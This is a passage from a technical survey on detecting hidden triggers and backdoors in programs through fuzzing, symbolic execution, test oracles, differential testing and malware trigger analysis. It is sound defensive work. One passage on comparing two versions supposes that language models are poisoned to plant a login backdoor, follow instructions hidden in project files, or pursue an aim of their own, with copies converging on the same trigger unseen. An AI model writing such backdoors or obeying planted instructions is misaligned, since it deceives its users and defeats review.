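Zalewski called Driller's approach viable in a reply to *'Driller' tool uses AFL* (Eißfeldt, 2016), but added that new bugs in real, well-fuzzed code would be stronger evidence than results on competition programs. Two years later, *QSYM* (Yun, Lee and colleagues, 2018) reported such bugs. It also measured the speed of existing engines on programs that compute checksums and hashes. Even with no forking and no formulas to solve, KLEE ran about 3,000 times slower than the normal program and angr more than 321,000 times slower, mostly because they simulate the program one instruction at a time.

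QSYM simulates only the instructions that handle input-dependent data and runs the rest directly on the processor. It also uses the real operating system, whereas angr at the time modelled 22 of Linux's 337 system calls. If the solver can't satisfy the whole path condition, QSYM solves only the last branch. Many of the resulting inputs are useless, but the fuzzer can identify them by running them, which takes almost no time. Because of these shortcuts, a QSYM search that finds nothing doesn't rule out any path.

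QSYM covered more code than Driller in 104 of the 126 competition programs and less in 18. It also found 13 new bugs in eight real programs, in three-hour runs on a single workstation. Google's OSS-Fuzz service had been fuzzing the same kinds of software for months, at 10 trillion inputs a day. One of the bugs was in the video tool ffmpeg, behind a condition that combines sums, XORs and shifts of several values derived from the file. QSYM got past the condition by changing seven bytes, and AFL then reached the bug.

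Poeplau and Francillon (2020), in *Symbolic execution with SymCC*, made the engine faster again by having the compiler build the symbolic part into the program. This requires source code, or at least something their compiler can read. They report that SymCC is on average 12 times as fast as KLEE, and it found two more vulnerabilities in OpenJPEG, an image library that others had already tested heavily.

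### Are solvers still worth the trouble?

There is a good case that a fuzzer can find ordinary triggers without a solver. In the program that Stephens and colleagues describe in most detail in the Driller paper, AFL first got stuck because it couldn't guess 13980 and 809110, each of which selects a mode of operation. The later obstacles they show are also comparisons with fixed constants. Getting past these comparisons took a solver in 2016, but comparison splitting or REDQUEEN should now handle all of them.

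The results on LAVA-M are similar. LAVA-M is a set of four Unix tools with 2,265 listed bugs, which researchers planted behind comparisons with fixed values, much as an attacker might plant a simple backdoor. In five hours, REDQUEEN found all but two of the bugs, while Yun and colleagues report 1,368 for QSYM. The two teams used different machines, and bugs planted this way suit REDQUEEN unusually well, so the gap is probably smaller on natural code.

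More recently, Kokkonis and colleagues tested 17 backdoored programs without a solver, using AFL++, which now includes both remedies. Seven of the backdoors were authentic, and the team had planted the other ten. Their tool, ROSA, detected every backdoor at least once in ten runs, taking an hour and a half on average. The runs that missed a backdoor did so because the fuzzer had not reached the trigger.

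Solvers also still have some old problems. Tu, Lee and colleagues (2025), in *Large Language Model-Driven Concolic Execution for Highly Structured Test Input Generation*, ran SymCC on four libraries that read XML, SQL, JavaScript and JSON. The parsers rejected between 85.3% and 99.9% of the solver's inputs because they were not valid in the format. In one case the path condition required a character no lower than "9", and the solver picked "9" itself, which turned the JavaScript word "return" into "r9turn". The new inputs are also the same length as the seed, so if a trigger needs a longer message, something else has to lengthen the seed first.

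Opinions on the hybrid design differ. *ColorGo* (2025), which presents a competing concolic tool, calls it cumbersome and inefficient because it combines two complicated components. But ColorGo's main experiments compare it with fuzzers that target a chosen part of the program, so they don't establish that criticism. *Adaptive and AI-Augmented Security Testing* (2026), a survey, considers QSYM competitive with pure fuzzing on many programs, based on earlier work rather than new measurements. Fuzzer developers have mostly built on coverage. *From Coverage to Causes* (2025) counts 15 coverage-guided tools among 19 fuzzers for JavaScript engines, and the additions it describes include smarter mutations and better test oracles.

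The best argument for keeping a solver is that averages are a poor guide when someone has chosen where to hide the code, and none of this answers it. Driller's solver didn't help on 113 of the 126 programs, but on the other 13 it let the fuzzer reach most of the code. That may not justify the effort of running a solver to find ordinary bugs, but a search for a backdoor can miss it because of a single unreached branch. The ffmpeg condition shows that branches this hard to reach occur in real code even without an attacker. Yun and colleagues compared QSYM only with plain AFL there, and AFL++ with both remedies might do better, but most of that condition mixes several values, which leaves REDQUEEN little to copy.

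But an attacker who plans for fuzzers can plan for solvers too, and a cryptographic hash stops both. A solver therefore adds most for triggers that are too tangled for mutation but still use simple arithmetic. Aschermann and colleagues recommend using the simpler method first and saving the complex ones for what remains. For a backdoor search, that means fuzzing with both remedies switched on, listing the branches that no input has taken, and using the concolic engine on those.

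If a trigger needs several messages in sequence, a fuzzer can build the sequence one message at a time as long as each correct message makes the program run new code. If the program only stores a number and checks it three messages later, it runs the same code whether or not the early messages are correct, so the fuzzer has no signal for which ones to keep.

| Trigger | Random testing | Modern fuzzing | Concolic execution |
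|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed 8-byte string | about 58 million years at 10,000 runs a second | usually seconds or minutes, by splitting or copying | one query, once a run reaches the comparison |
| Arithmetic relation between fields | depends on how many inputs satisfy it | easy if one side is a raw field; otherwise unreliable | usually one query if the arithmetic is simple |
| 4-byte checksum in front of the trigger | one input in 4.3 billion passes | REDQUEEN patches the check and repairs the input afterwards | can solve simple sums; slow on long inputs |
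| Sequence of messages | very unlikely beyond a short sequence | works if each message reaches new code | works for short sequences, but each extra message can multiply the number of runs |

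## How does a test recognise hidden behaviour once it has been reached?

Sudo is a Unix command that checks a user's password and then runs another command with a different user's rights, usually greater ones. Kokkonis and colleagues explain their tool ROSA with a backdoored copy of it. In simplified form, the function that checks the password becomes:

```c
int ok = check(password);
if (strcmp(password, "let_me_in") == 0)
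    ok = 1;
return ok;
```

A backdoored program lets anyone who types "let_me_in" act as root. A modern fuzzer finds this password in about eight minutes. But when the fuzzer enters it, the program only compares two strings, sets a variable and returns. These operations are all legal, so the program doesn't crash, and sanitizers, which are extra checks that a compiler inserts to catch misuse of memory, don't report an error.

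Crash detection works for ordinary bugs without any knowledge of the program's purpose, because no program should read memory it doesn't own. But sudo is meant to run commands as root. Doing so is wrong here only because the user didn't give the right password, and a test can't detect that without information about what should have happened. Supplying that information is known as the oracle problem.

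Deliberate bugs are an exception. Kokkonis and colleagues point out that a fuzzer with sanitizers may well find a buffer overflow that an attacker planted to look like a mistake. An explicit backdoor can't be passed off as a mistake in the same way, but it doesn't cause a crash that the fuzzer could detect.

### Stating what must not happen

A tester who knows what a device is supposed to protect can write it down as a rule, such as "nobody sees the camera's pictures without logging in". Shoshitaishvili, Wang and colleagues (2015), in *Firmalice*, built a tool that searches for violations of such rules in firmware, the software inside devices like routers and printers. It works on compiled code, because manufacturers seldom publish the source:

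1. An analyst describes the privileged operation. The description can be a text that the device must not print, an action such as opening a certain file, an address in memory, or a location in the code. Firmalice finds the instructions that carry the operation out.
2. Starting from those instructions, it works backwards and keeps only the code that affects whether a run gets there. This is called a backward slice.
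3. It runs the slice symbolically, starting where the user's input comes in, and looks for paths that reach the privileged operation.
4. For each such path, it uses the solver to check whether the path condition allows only one input.

The last step is the oracle, which decides whether the behaviour reached is hidden. Suppose a login function accepts the user name "GO" with the password "ON", and otherwise compares the input with a stored name and password. Both routes lead to the same command prompt. On the backdoor route, only one pair of inputs satisfies the path condition, and anyone with a copy of the firmware can work it out. On the normal route, the input has to match stored values that the firmware doesn't contain, so the solver can satisfy the condition with almost anything. Shoshitaishvili and colleagues call the backdoor route's property input determinism, and Firmalice uses it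 to tell a backdoor from a proper login without knowing which function does the checking.

Firmalice also treats anything the device outputs before login as known to the attacker. If a device displays its serial number and derives a factory password from it, Firmalice counts the password as one the attacker can compute, even though it appears nowhere in the code.

The team tested Firmalice on three devices in which others had already reported backdoors. In a networked camera, it found a fixed user name and password in 31 minutes. For a Dell printer, the rule was that an outsider must not change the region of memory that held its settings. Slicing reduced the printer's firmware from 151,005 basic blocks (runs of instructions with no branch inside) to 532. Symbolic execution of those 532 blocks still took 11 hours and 45 minutes, and produced a network packet that gets past the login.

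On the third device, a smart electricity meter, Firmalice found nothing, and the team assumed that it had missed the backdoor. They checked the firmware by hand, tried the attack on a real meter, and found that the secret credentials worked only for someone who had already logged in with valid ones. An outsider could not use them to get in. The researcher who had reported the backdoor confirmed that the team had misunderstood the report. Firmalice could explore every path through this slice, partly because the meter limits the length of user input.

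Writing the rule takes the most effort. Watching video without a password is fine on a streaming box but a serious breach on a security camera, and Shoshitaishvili and colleagues leave that judgement to a person. A rule also covers only the privileged states its author thought of. Thomas and Francillon give the example of a Q-See video recorder, where a secret password can open an alternative control panel that normal administrators never see. A rule about the normal panel would miss this backdoor, and an analyst who knew enough to write a rule about the alternative panel would already have done most of the work of finding it.

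An attacker can also evade the test for a single solution with a backdoor that accepts many passwords, such as any number divisible by 10. Firmalice classifies this as a proper login. To save time, Firmalice replaces 49 standard library functions with short descriptions of what they should do, so it can't detect a backdoor inside one of them.

Three other tools need less knowledge of the device, but they only show the analyst where to look for hidden behaviour. *WEASEL*, which Schuster and Holz presented in 2013, tests server programs by sending logins and commands that follow the protocol and comparing which code runs each time. It uses the differences to locate the code that accepts or rejects a login and the code that handles each command. The analyst then inspects that code for undocumented commands and suspicious calls. Thomas and Francillon note that WEASEL considers only one source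 of input. It would miss a backdoor in the web server of Tenda routers, which listens on a separate UDP port.

A tool with a different oracle can easily detect the Tenda backdoor. In *HumIDIFy*, Thomas, Garcia and Chothia use machine learning to guess what kind of program a file is, then check it against a handwritten profile of how such programs behave. Web servers communicate over TCP, so one that also uses UDP is suspicious. HumIDIFy flagged nine programs in a sample of 50 firmware images, including the Tenda server. A web server with a hard-coded password still fits the profile, and the tool isn't meant to detect such passwords.

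Thomas, Chothia and Garcia (2017) also looked for hard-coded passwords, using a different tool, *Stringer*, which scores each fixed string in a program by how much code a user can reach only by matching it. They ran it on 2,451,532 programs from 7,590 firmware images. After searching the results for words like "admin" and "root", they found three sets of hard-coded credentials, two of which nobody had documented before. Kokkonis and colleagues later concluded that one of those two, in a TRENDnet router, was a harmless way of handling users who had left their credentials empty. A high score shows only that matching a string gives access to a lot of code, which is also true of a file server's normal commands.

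### Comparing an input with its neighbours

ROSA assumes that if a program handles two inputs in nearly the same way internally, they should have nearly the same effect on the outside world, so it needs no rule about the device. This kind of oracle, called *metamorphic*, checks a relation between two runs, so nobody has to know the correct result of either. For example, every wrong password should make sudo print an error message, but the wrong password "let_me_in" makes it start a command as another user.

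To measure the effect on the outside world, ROSA records system calls, the requests that a program makes to the operating system when it wants to open a file, send data or start another program. If only the password varied, a tester could simply record the system calls for one wrong password and compare all the others with it. But sudo also takes user names, commands and many options, and sorting all the combinations into groups by hand would be hopeless. ROSA does it approximately, using the fuzzer's coverage map:

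1. It fuzzes the program for one minute and saves inputs that cover different combinations of edges, the jumps between blocks of code. These are the representative inputs.
2. It then fuzzes for much longer. For each new input, it finds the representative input with the most similar set of edges.
3. It compares the types of system call that the two inputs cause. If there is any difference, it reports the new input, unless it has already reported the same difference from the same representative.
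4. A person runs both inputs under a tool that prints system calls, and decides whether the extra ones are legitimate.

Similarity here is Hamming distance, the number of positions in which two lists of yes-or-no values differ. Kokkonis and colleagues illustrate it with a program that has four edges and three available system calls:

| Input | Edge 1 | Edge 2 | Edge 3 | Edge 4 | Distance from new input | System calls |
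|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| New input | yes | yes | yes | yes | | read, open |
| A | yes | no | yes | no | 2 | open |
| B | no | yes | no | no | 3 | not needed |

A is closer, so ROSA compares the new input with A. The new input causes a "read" and A doesn't, so the distance between their system calls is 1. ROSA reports any input for which this distance is above zero. If A and B had been equally close, ROSA would have reported the new input only if its calls differed from both.

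A report usually takes about two minutes to check. In a backdoored copy of the file server ProFTPD, the suspicious input contained a HELP command followed by a nonsense word. It made the server switch to the root user and start a shell, which the neighbouring input did not do.

The sudo example works only if the representative inputs don't include a successful login. If they did, the closest neighbour of "let_me_in" would probably be that login, because both run the code that starts the command. Their system calls would then match, so ROSA would not report the backdoor. Kokkonis and colleagues avoid this in their explanation by fuzzing with wrong passwords only. Testers looking for login backdoors should therefore be careful about putting valid credentials in the seeds, although the usual fuzzing advice is to start from valid inputs.

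The length of the first stage involves a similar trade-off. If it is too short, ROSA misses some kinds of legitimate input and later reports them as suspicious, but a stage that is too long may let the fuzzer hit the backdoor and save it as normal behaviour. The team tried lengths from 30 seconds to 20 minutes, and 72% of runs found the backdoor even with the worst setting. With a one-minute first stage, the fuzzer hit the backdoor during that stage in about ten of 180 runs, but ROSA still recognised it in all of those runs through other inputs.

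#### How well it works

The 17 backdoors in ROSA's trials form a benchmark called ROSARUM, which the team had to build because samples from older papers had disappeared or ran only on obsolete devices. The seven authentic backdoors come from four routers and three open-source servers. The ten synthetic ones are the sudo example and nine that a researcher not involved in developing ROSA planted in widely used software such as the database SQLite and the image library libpng. ROSA's developers searched for those nine without knowing how they worked.

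ROSA had ten eight-hour runs on each backdoor, plus ten more with different seeds on the one in a Belkin router's web server. It found the backdoor in 156 of the 180 runs. An analyst would have had to check about seven randomly chosen inputs per run for a 95% chance of including a real trigger, and up to 31 for SQLite, the worst case.

The Belkin server accounts for 13 of the 24 failures. It runs a system command for anyone who requests a certain web address. Kokkonis and colleagues traced one such request in a talk in January 2026. Its closest representative was a plain request for the home page, which only read and wrote data, while the secret request also created a process and ran a shell in it. ROSA's oracle can easily detect such a difference, but with the standard seeds for web servers, the fuzzer never produced the secret request in ten runs. With very short seeds containing little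 except a web address, it succeeded in seven runs out of ten, because more of its mutations changed the address. The team chose these seeds because addresses are a convenient place to hide a key. This is sensible, but the location of this key was already public, so the seven successes are a generous estimate of what a tester would achieve on an unknown server.

ROSA recognised every backdoor that the fuzzer triggered. Stringer, the only older tool that still worked, found 4 of the 17 backdoors and left the analyst with an average of 308 strings to check. It is still worth running first because it is so fast. It found the trigger in the sound library libsndfile in five seconds, while ROSA took more than five hours on average.

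The oracle's perfect record is on 17 backdoors that all change which types of system call the program makes. Kokkonis and colleagues argue that a backdoor must do this to have any meaningful effect on the system around it. That is convincing for a payload that starts a shell, but ROSA compares only the types of call, not their contents. A payload that makes a web server open and send a password file instead of a page could therefore look the same as normal behaviour. A payload that only changes a number in the server's reply needs no new system call.

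### Comparing two programs

Suppose that a shop charges 20 cents an item, or 18 cents in orders of 100 or more. Here are two functions that compute the price in cents:

```c
uint32_t f(uint32_t q) {
    return q >= 100 ? 18*q : 20*q;
}

uint32_t g(uint32_t q) {
    uint32_t p = 20*q;
    if (q > 99)     p = p - 2*q;
    if (q == 73113) p = 0;
    return p;
}
```

An order of 73,113 items should cost $13,160.34, and g gives it away. Neither function makes a system call, so ROSA would have nothing to compare. But a symbolic engine can run both functions on the same symbol q and put one question to the solver: is there an input on which f and g differ? As a formula, this is f(q) ≠ g(q), and the engine checks it for each combination of paths:

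| Quantity | f(q) | g(q) | Can they differ? |
|---|---|---|---|
| below 100 | 20q | 20q | no |
| 100 or more, except 73,113 | 18q | 20q − 2q | no |
| 73,113 | 1,316,034 | 0 | yes |

The solver returns q = 73,113. Repeating the query with that value excluded gives "unsatisfiable", so the two functions agree on every other 32-bit number. Neither query requires anyone to specify what an order should cost.

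In 2008, Cadar, Dunbar and Engler used KLEE in this way to prove that an optimised remainder function gives the same result as the ordinary one for every non-zero divisor. They also compared Coreutils commands with their counterparts in Busybox, a compact set of Unix tools for small devices, and found many differences in behaviour.

A fuzzer can make the same comparison if the harness calls both functions and deliberately crashes when the results differ. This technique, called differential testing, turns a silent wrong answer into a crash, the one event that every fuzzer detects. Unlike the solver, it can't prove that the functions agree. The tester doesn't even need a fuzzer for the price function. If the shop accepts orders of up to 100,000 items, trying every quantity takes ten seconds at 10,000 runs a second. This trigger is easy to reach, but it stays hidden because nobody would notice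 the result.

A difference doesn't have to be a backdoor. If the programmer of g had written "q > 100" by mistake, an order of exactly 100 items would cost $20 instead of $18, and the solver might return 100 before it got to 73,113. The tester has to fix or exclude each innocent difference before looking for the next. Large programs can have many innocent differences, such as in rounding or the wording of error messages, and a person or an AI reviewer has to decide which differences matter.

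The method also requires a second program. Sometimes one already exists, such as another implementation of the same file format or the previous version of the same program, which the tool LILY uses. Otherwise somebody has to write one, and it may have the same faults as the first.

#### Do independent versions fail independently?

The comparison can't find an error that both price functions share, because the solver reports only differences between their results. Eighteen times 2,147,483,648 is exactly nine times 2^32, so the result wraps round to zero and both functions return a price of zero for an order of that size.

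Knight and Leveson (1986), in *An Experimental Evaluation of the Assumption of Independence in Multiversion Programming*, measured how often separately written programs fail on the same input. Students at two universities independently wrote 27 versions of a missile-defence program from the same specification, and the researchers ran a million random tests on all of them. Most versions were very reliable, but at least two failed together on 1,255 tests, far more than if their failures had been independent. One reason is that some parts of a problem are hard for everyone, so different people make mistakes in the same places.

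This is a problem for anyone who uses a second version to find ordinary bugs, but it matters less for hidden triggers. Pricing an order of 73,113 items is not difficult, so a programmer who has never heard of the trigger has no reason to get it wrong. Two versions will share an arbitrary trigger only if both got it from a common source.

Two versions from one language model may well have a common source. It depends on how the trigger got into the code:

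- If the model made a random slip in one answer, a second answer will probably not repeat it. A misunderstanding of the task is more likely to recur.
- If someone poisoned the model so that it always writes the user name "qz81" into login pages, both versions will accept "qz81" and the comparison will find no difference.
- If the model reacts to a cue in the prompt, both versions are affected when both prompts contain the cue. Rewording one of the prompts might remove it, but the tester doesn't know which words to change.
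- If an attacker hid instructions in the project's files, any model that reads those files may follow them, including one from another company.
- If the model has an aim of its own, two copies could settle on the same trigger by the same reasoning, without exchanging a message.

Using a second model from a different developer helps with the poisoned model, unless both developers trained on the same poisoned examples. Giving the second model only the specification, and not the project's files, keeps it from reading the hidden instructions. A person could also write the second version, which is realistic for a price function but much less so for a web server. The Knight and Leveson experiment doesn't show how much independence any of these steps adds, because its programmers made only honest mistakes.

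### When the only symptom is a wrong value

Without a second program, a tester can still write down facts that should hold for every result. A *property test* generates many inputs and checks such a fact on each one. For the price function, one such fact is that an order of at least one item costs more than zero, which g violates at 73,113.

Property tests still have to reach the trigger. QuickCheck, the tool that made them popular, tries 100 random inputs by default. If it draws quantities from one to a million, its chance of drawing 73,113 is about one in 10,000. It is better to use the property as the test oracle for a fuzzer or a symbolic engine. The engine searches for a quantity q above zero whose price is zero, and it may first return 2,147,483,648, where the multiplication wraps round. That is a real bug, but not the one the tester was looking for. Limiting the search to orders of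 up to a million items leaves 73,113 as the only answer.

Good properties are harder to write than they look. The correct function would fail a test that "a larger order never costs less than a smaller one", because at this shop 99 items cost $19.80 and 100 items cost $18. "The price is between 18 and 20 cents an item" is true, and it catches any payload that makes an order free. But it misses one that charges the bulk rate for an order of 73 items, which would then cost $13.14 instead of $14.60. An attacker who can read the tests can choose a wrong value that passes all of them.

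It often helps to specify what a function must not change. The 2003 backdoor in Linux's wait4 function changed the current user's identity, which waiting for another process to finish should never do. A test that compared the user's identity before and after each call would have exposed the backdoor on the first input that triggered it. The test would not have needed a second kernel for comparison or a description of everything else wait4 does.

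For some tasks, a short property is a complete specification. The output of a function that sorts numbers must be in order and contain the same numbers as the input. Any wrong value breaks one of these conditions, so a payload can't alter the result undetected. A program that compresses files is nearly as easy to check, because decompressing the output must give back the original file. For the price function, the only complete specification is the price list, and a tester who turns that into code is reimplementing f.

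Some functions have no agreed right answer. Suppose a program scores loan applications and adds a few points when the applicant has one particular postcode and date of birth. The score stays within its normal range and the program makes its usual system calls, so neither looks unusual. A small difference from a second version without the trigger wouldn't reveal it either, because the two versions would score applications slightly differently anyway. A tester could require that changing only the postcode never moves the score by more than a point, but this works only if the program would follow that rule without the trigger, and someone has to think of the rule before the search begins.

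## What if the trigger is a date, a machine or a network message?

Most of the triggers so far arrive as input, such as a password, a network packet or the size of an order. Davis Lu's kill switch depended instead on an entry in the company directory. Symbolic execution can miss a trigger like that because the solver varies only the values someone has declared symbolic, and everything else keeps its value on the test machine.

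This program has a payload for the year 2030:

```c
time_t now = time(NULL);
if (now >= 1893456000)    /* 1 January 2030 */
    payload();
```

The function `time` returns the number of seconds since the start of 1970. Suppose a tester runs a concolic engine on this program at midnight on 5 December 2026 without treating the clock as an input. The program compares 1,796,428,800 with 1,893,456,000. Both are ordinary numbers, so the engine records no condition that it could reverse. It finds no other path to explore, stops after one run and misses the payload.

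Now suppose the tester declares the result of `time` symbolic and calls it τ. The same run records the condition τ < 1,893,456,000. The engine reverses it, and the solver returns τ = 1,893,456,000, which is midnight on 1 January 2030. To confirm the result, the tester sets an isolated machine's clock to that moment and reruns the program.

A fuzzing harness that replaced the clock with a random unsigned 32-bit number would easily meet the condition, because more than half of its guesses would fall after the date. It is harder to know that the trigger depends on the clock, or on the machine's name, the files on its disk or the replies it gets from a server.

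### Three ways to supply the surroundings

Programs read the real clock through the operating system, which is far too large to explore symbolically along with every program that uses it. One solution is to use a hand-written substitute, called an environment model. KLEE's developers wrote C models for about 40 Unix system calls, including a small file system whose files can have symbolic contents. With these, KLEE can compute what a file would have to contain to set off a payload.

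Models take a lot of work to write, and they leave gaps. If KLEE has no model for an outside function, it runs the real function and continues with the value it returns, so the time read from an unmodelled clock stays concrete. Some services are hard to model at all. Botacin and Grégio (2021) note in *Malware MultiVerse* that many engines don't support starting a new process or passing messages between processes, although malware often does both.

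S2E avoids most of this work because it runs a real operating system and makes only the values the tester chooses symbolic. *Analyzing trigger-based malware with S2E* (Herrera, 2023) demonstrates this on a Windows program that attacks a website at 10:06 on 9 November. Herrera intercepts the Windows function GetLocalTime, lets it run as usual, then marks the 16 bytes it returns as symbolic. S2E finds the month, day, hour and minute that start the attack.

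Labeling a value is not always enough. The ransomware WannaCry tries to open a certain web address and stops if it succeeds. Herrera replaces the function that opens the address with one whose success depends on a single symbolic byte, so S2E follows both outcomes. But on the successful path, WannaCry later closes a connection that was never opened, so Herrera has to replace the closing function as well. Even with a real operating system, the tester still has to write a small model for each such response. Herrera also lists scalability as a problem.

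The approach that takes the least effort is concretisation, which replaces an unknown value with an actual one. Suppose a program reads a name from the user and runs its payload if a file with that name exists. The name is symbolic, but the real operating system can only look up an actual name. The engine picks one, say "a", finds no such file, and continues with the name fixed at "a". Everything it reports afterwards is true for "a", but it no longer considers any other name, including the one that would trigger the payload. If it lets the name vary again but keeps the answer "no such file", it will wrongly treat every file as missing.

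### When the model is wrong

An over-permissive model allows values that the real environment never produces. In Herrera's example, S2E's solution has the year 0, which Windows would never return. This does no harm because the program ignores the year. But if a program checked for 30 February, S2E would use the same model and report a trigger date that a working system clock would never return.

A model of the clock must also handle repeated readings. Suppose a payload runs only if the second reading is earlier than the first. If each reading gets its own unrestricted symbol, the solver might assign 2030 to the first and 2026 to the second. A steady clock never produces such readings, but they could occur if someone set the clock back between them.

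Giving every reading the same symbol removes this false trigger, but it makes the model too strict. For example, a program might note the time when it starts and run its payload if a later reading is more than 1,800 seconds higher. With one symbol for both readings, the condition becomes τ > τ + 1800, which is unsatisfiable, so the engine rules out a payload that would run after half an hour. A better model uses a new symbol for each reading and requires τ₂ ≥ τ₁.

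A tester looking for backdoors should usually prefer a model that allows too much, because the tester can rule out a false trigger by trying it on a real machine but has nothing to check if the model misses a real one. Such a model produces more paths to explore and more reports to test.

Botacin and Grégio apply this approach extensively in their tool MalVerse. They assume that the path a program takes depends entirely on what its function calls return, so MalVerse replaces the calls with stand-ins that return free symbols. A statistical classifier picks out the functions that look malicious. MalVerse then generates a library that forces the required return values and runs the malware with it in an ordinary sandbox, an isolated environment that records what a program does. The sandbox can handle new processes and messages that the symbolic engine could not. But because the library imposes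 the return values, the run shows only what the malware would do if it received them, not whether it ever would receive them.

### Bringing malware out of hiding

Malware analysts faced this problem early, because sandboxes usually recorded a single run. A virus triggered by a date or a command could look harmless in the report.

Moser, Kruegel and Kirda (2007), in *Exploring Multiple Execution Paths for Malware Analysis*, extended a sandbox to go back and try the other side of a branch. Their tool runs a Windows program in an emulator and labels the data the program reads from seven sources, including the clock, files, the network and the Windows registry. When a branch depends on labelled data, the tool saves a snapshot of the program. After the run ends, it restores the snapshot, uses a solver to find a value that reverses the branch, and updates every copy of the old value in memory,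 along with the results computed from it.

A remote server can't be rewound in this way. If the program sent the same message twice after a restart, the server would probably drop the connection. The tool therefore reports every connection and every sent message as successful, and answers each request for data with random characters. It labels these characters so that the solver can later replace them with the commands the program checks for.

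The team ran the tool on 308 malware samples from an anti-virus company and did not select the samples itself. Of these, 172 made decisions based on the labelled data. Exploring other branches reached over 10% more code in 151 samples, and more than three times as much code in 43. The largest increase came from a worm that ran its payload only if its own file name contained "upu.exe".

The tool also found the date check in the Blaster worm, which attacked a website only if the day was after the 15th and the month was August or later. The Kriz virus checked for a file called KRIZED.TT6. If the file was missing, Kriz copied itself into the system folder and stopped, so a single run would have shown only the installation.

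These coverage figures don't measure how many hidden payloads the tool found. Some of the new code only handled errors. In several samples, the new path was the one that ends the program when another copy is already running. The model was also sometimes too permissive. To pass a check that a pointer was not null, the tool gave the pointer an arbitrary value, and the program often crashed when it used that pointer.

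Speed was another limit. The team allowed 20 seconds per path and 100 seconds per sample, and 42% of the samples still had unexplored paths when time ran out. The solver also handled only linear arithmetic, so a single XOR before a check was enough to hide the code behind it. Moser and colleagues suggest treating a large number of unsolvable branches as a warning sign in itself.

Brumley, Hartwig and colleagues, in *Automatically Identifying Trigger-based Behavior in Malware*, developed a similar tool, MineSweeper, at about the same time. It uses EXE's solver, STP, so it can handle XOR and other bitwise operations. The user first chooses the types of trigger to look for, such as the clock or network messages, and tells MineSweeper where in memory each value arrives. If the user doesn't know what to choose, MineSweeper lists the inputs the program reads. MineSweeper runs most instructions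 normally, since at most one in about 20,000 involved trigger data in the team's tests.

They tried it on two email worms, a commercial keylogger and Tribe Flood Network, a tool that attacks websites on command:

| Program | Trigger found | Branches on trigger data | Total time |
|---|---|---|---|
| NetSky | 26 February 2004, between 6 and 9 a.m. | 6 | 9 minutes |
| MyDoom | attacks on 1 and 3 February 2004; stops spreading on 12 February | 11 | 28 minutes |
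| Perfect Keylogger | a chosen word in the window title | 2 | 2 minutes |
| Tribe Flood Network | command values in network packets | 14 | 21 minutes |

The keylogger took only two minutes because the team wrote a short summary for MineSweeper to use in place of the code of `strstr`, a standard function that looks for one string within another. Before that, MineSweeper branched on every character inside `strstr` and made very slow progress. System calls with symbolic arguments need summaries too. Brumley and colleagues also say that MineSweeper examines only paths of limited length and may give up on formulas that take too long to solve.

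MineSweeper found all the previously known triggers in these four programs. That is good evidence that the method works on real malware, but four programs are too few to estimate how often it would fail on others. Covering whole programs is still difficult in more recent work. *Practical Ransomware Analysis with symbolic execution* (de Jamblinne de Meux, 2025) explored every path in the ransomware GonnaCry, but fully explored only one of WannaCry's three components.

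### Looking for suspicious checks in Android apps

Both malware teams started with programs they knew to be malicious, so recognising a payload was fairly easy. An app store has to find a few bad apps among many good ones. In *TriggerScope*, Fratantonio, Bianchi and colleagues (2016) tried to do this by examining the check that triggers the payload instead of the payload itself. They reasoned that a logic bomb must run only in narrow circumstances, while its payload may look like normal behaviour. For example, a navigation app could start sending soldiers on a longer route after a certain date, using the same network requests as before.

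TriggerScope analyses an app's code without running it, so the test machine's clock doesn't matter. It follows values through the code symbolically and labels those that come from the clock, the phone's location or incoming text messages. It looks for checks that compare a labelled value with something fixed, such as a date or a password. If such a check controls a sensitive operation, such as using the network or writing a file, TriggerScope reports it.

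The team chose 9,582 apps from Google's store that used the time, location or text messages. TriggerScope found a check on one of these in 1,386 apps, and a narrow check in 462. In 117 of those 462, the narrow check controlled a sensitive operation. After filters removed some plainly harmless cases, 35 apps remained. The team counted all 35 as false alarms, or 0.38% of the apps that TriggerScope finished analysing.

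Two of those 35 were real discoveries. RemoteLock lets people lock and unlock their phone by texting it their own password, but it also accepted a long fixed string, which the team used to unlock a phone. MyRemotePhone sent the phone's location to anyone who texted it a message such as "MPS: gps".

TriggerScope also flagged all 14 malicious apps in the trial. Eleven came from a team that the US defence research agency DARPA had brought in to write stealthy malware, and only three were real-world malware. To look for missed triggers in the ordinary apps, the researchers inspected the 82 apps that the filters had discarded and 20 others in which TriggerScope had found nothing suspicious. They spent about ten minutes on each of the 20, and could easily have missed a well-hidden trigger.

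Samhi and Bartel (2021), in *On The (In)Effectiveness of Static Logic Bomb Detection for Android Apps*, got very different results. TriggerScope was not publicly available, so they built their own version, TSOpen, from the published description. They tested it on 11,338 apps selected in the same way. TSOpen finished analysing 7,297 and flagged 3,099 of them. They give the rate as just over 27%, but this counts the apps that TSOpen failed to analyse. The rate is 42% if only the analysed apps are counted, as the TriggerScope team did.

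Samhi and Bartel then tried to explain the gap. Longer or shorter time limits, older apps and different ways of tracing function calls made little difference. Ignoring well-known libraries still left 1,701 flagged apps. They got the rate down to about 0.3% in two ways, both with serious drawbacks. One was to drop over 90% of the operations on the sensitive list, which would make TSOpen miss between 70% and 95% of malicious apps. The other was to examine only code in the app's own package. This leaves out more than 93% of the code in some apps, and an attacker could evade it by renaming a package.

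The two tools were not compared on the same full set of apps, because the TriggerScope team had lost its list of ordinary apps, shared only three of the 14 malicious ones, and could not run its tool on the new set. TSOpen found the known triggers in all three malicious apps, and the TriggerScope team saw no significant problem with TSOpen's design. But TSOpen may apply a looser rule to time checks, which make up most of its reports. One typical false alarm came from a library that keeps trying to open the camera until a time limit runs out. TriggerScope might have ignored this check, because Fratantonio and colleagues describe labelling each reading of the clock separately, partly to distinguish recurring checks from fixed dates.

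The original 0.38% could therefore be correct for TriggerScope, but following the paper probably won't reproduce it. TSOpen is still useful to someone who already suspects an app. Samhi and Bartel examined 200 apps by hand, and TSOpen's reports let them locate any malicious code in under two minutes on average. They also found ordinary apps with the same kinds of check as malware, including one that compared the date with a fixed value to see whether a free trial had expired.

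TriggerScope handles only three sources of triggers, and an attacker can avoid them by moving the decision to a server. The app would then query the server to find out whether to act, and its code would not contain the date or location. Fratantonio and colleagues reply that the app must still check the server's response, and that an extended version of TriggerScope could detect this check. But many legitimate apps also act on a server's response, so such a check would be much weaker evidence of a hidden trigger than a check for a fixed date.

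### Sabotage dated 2027

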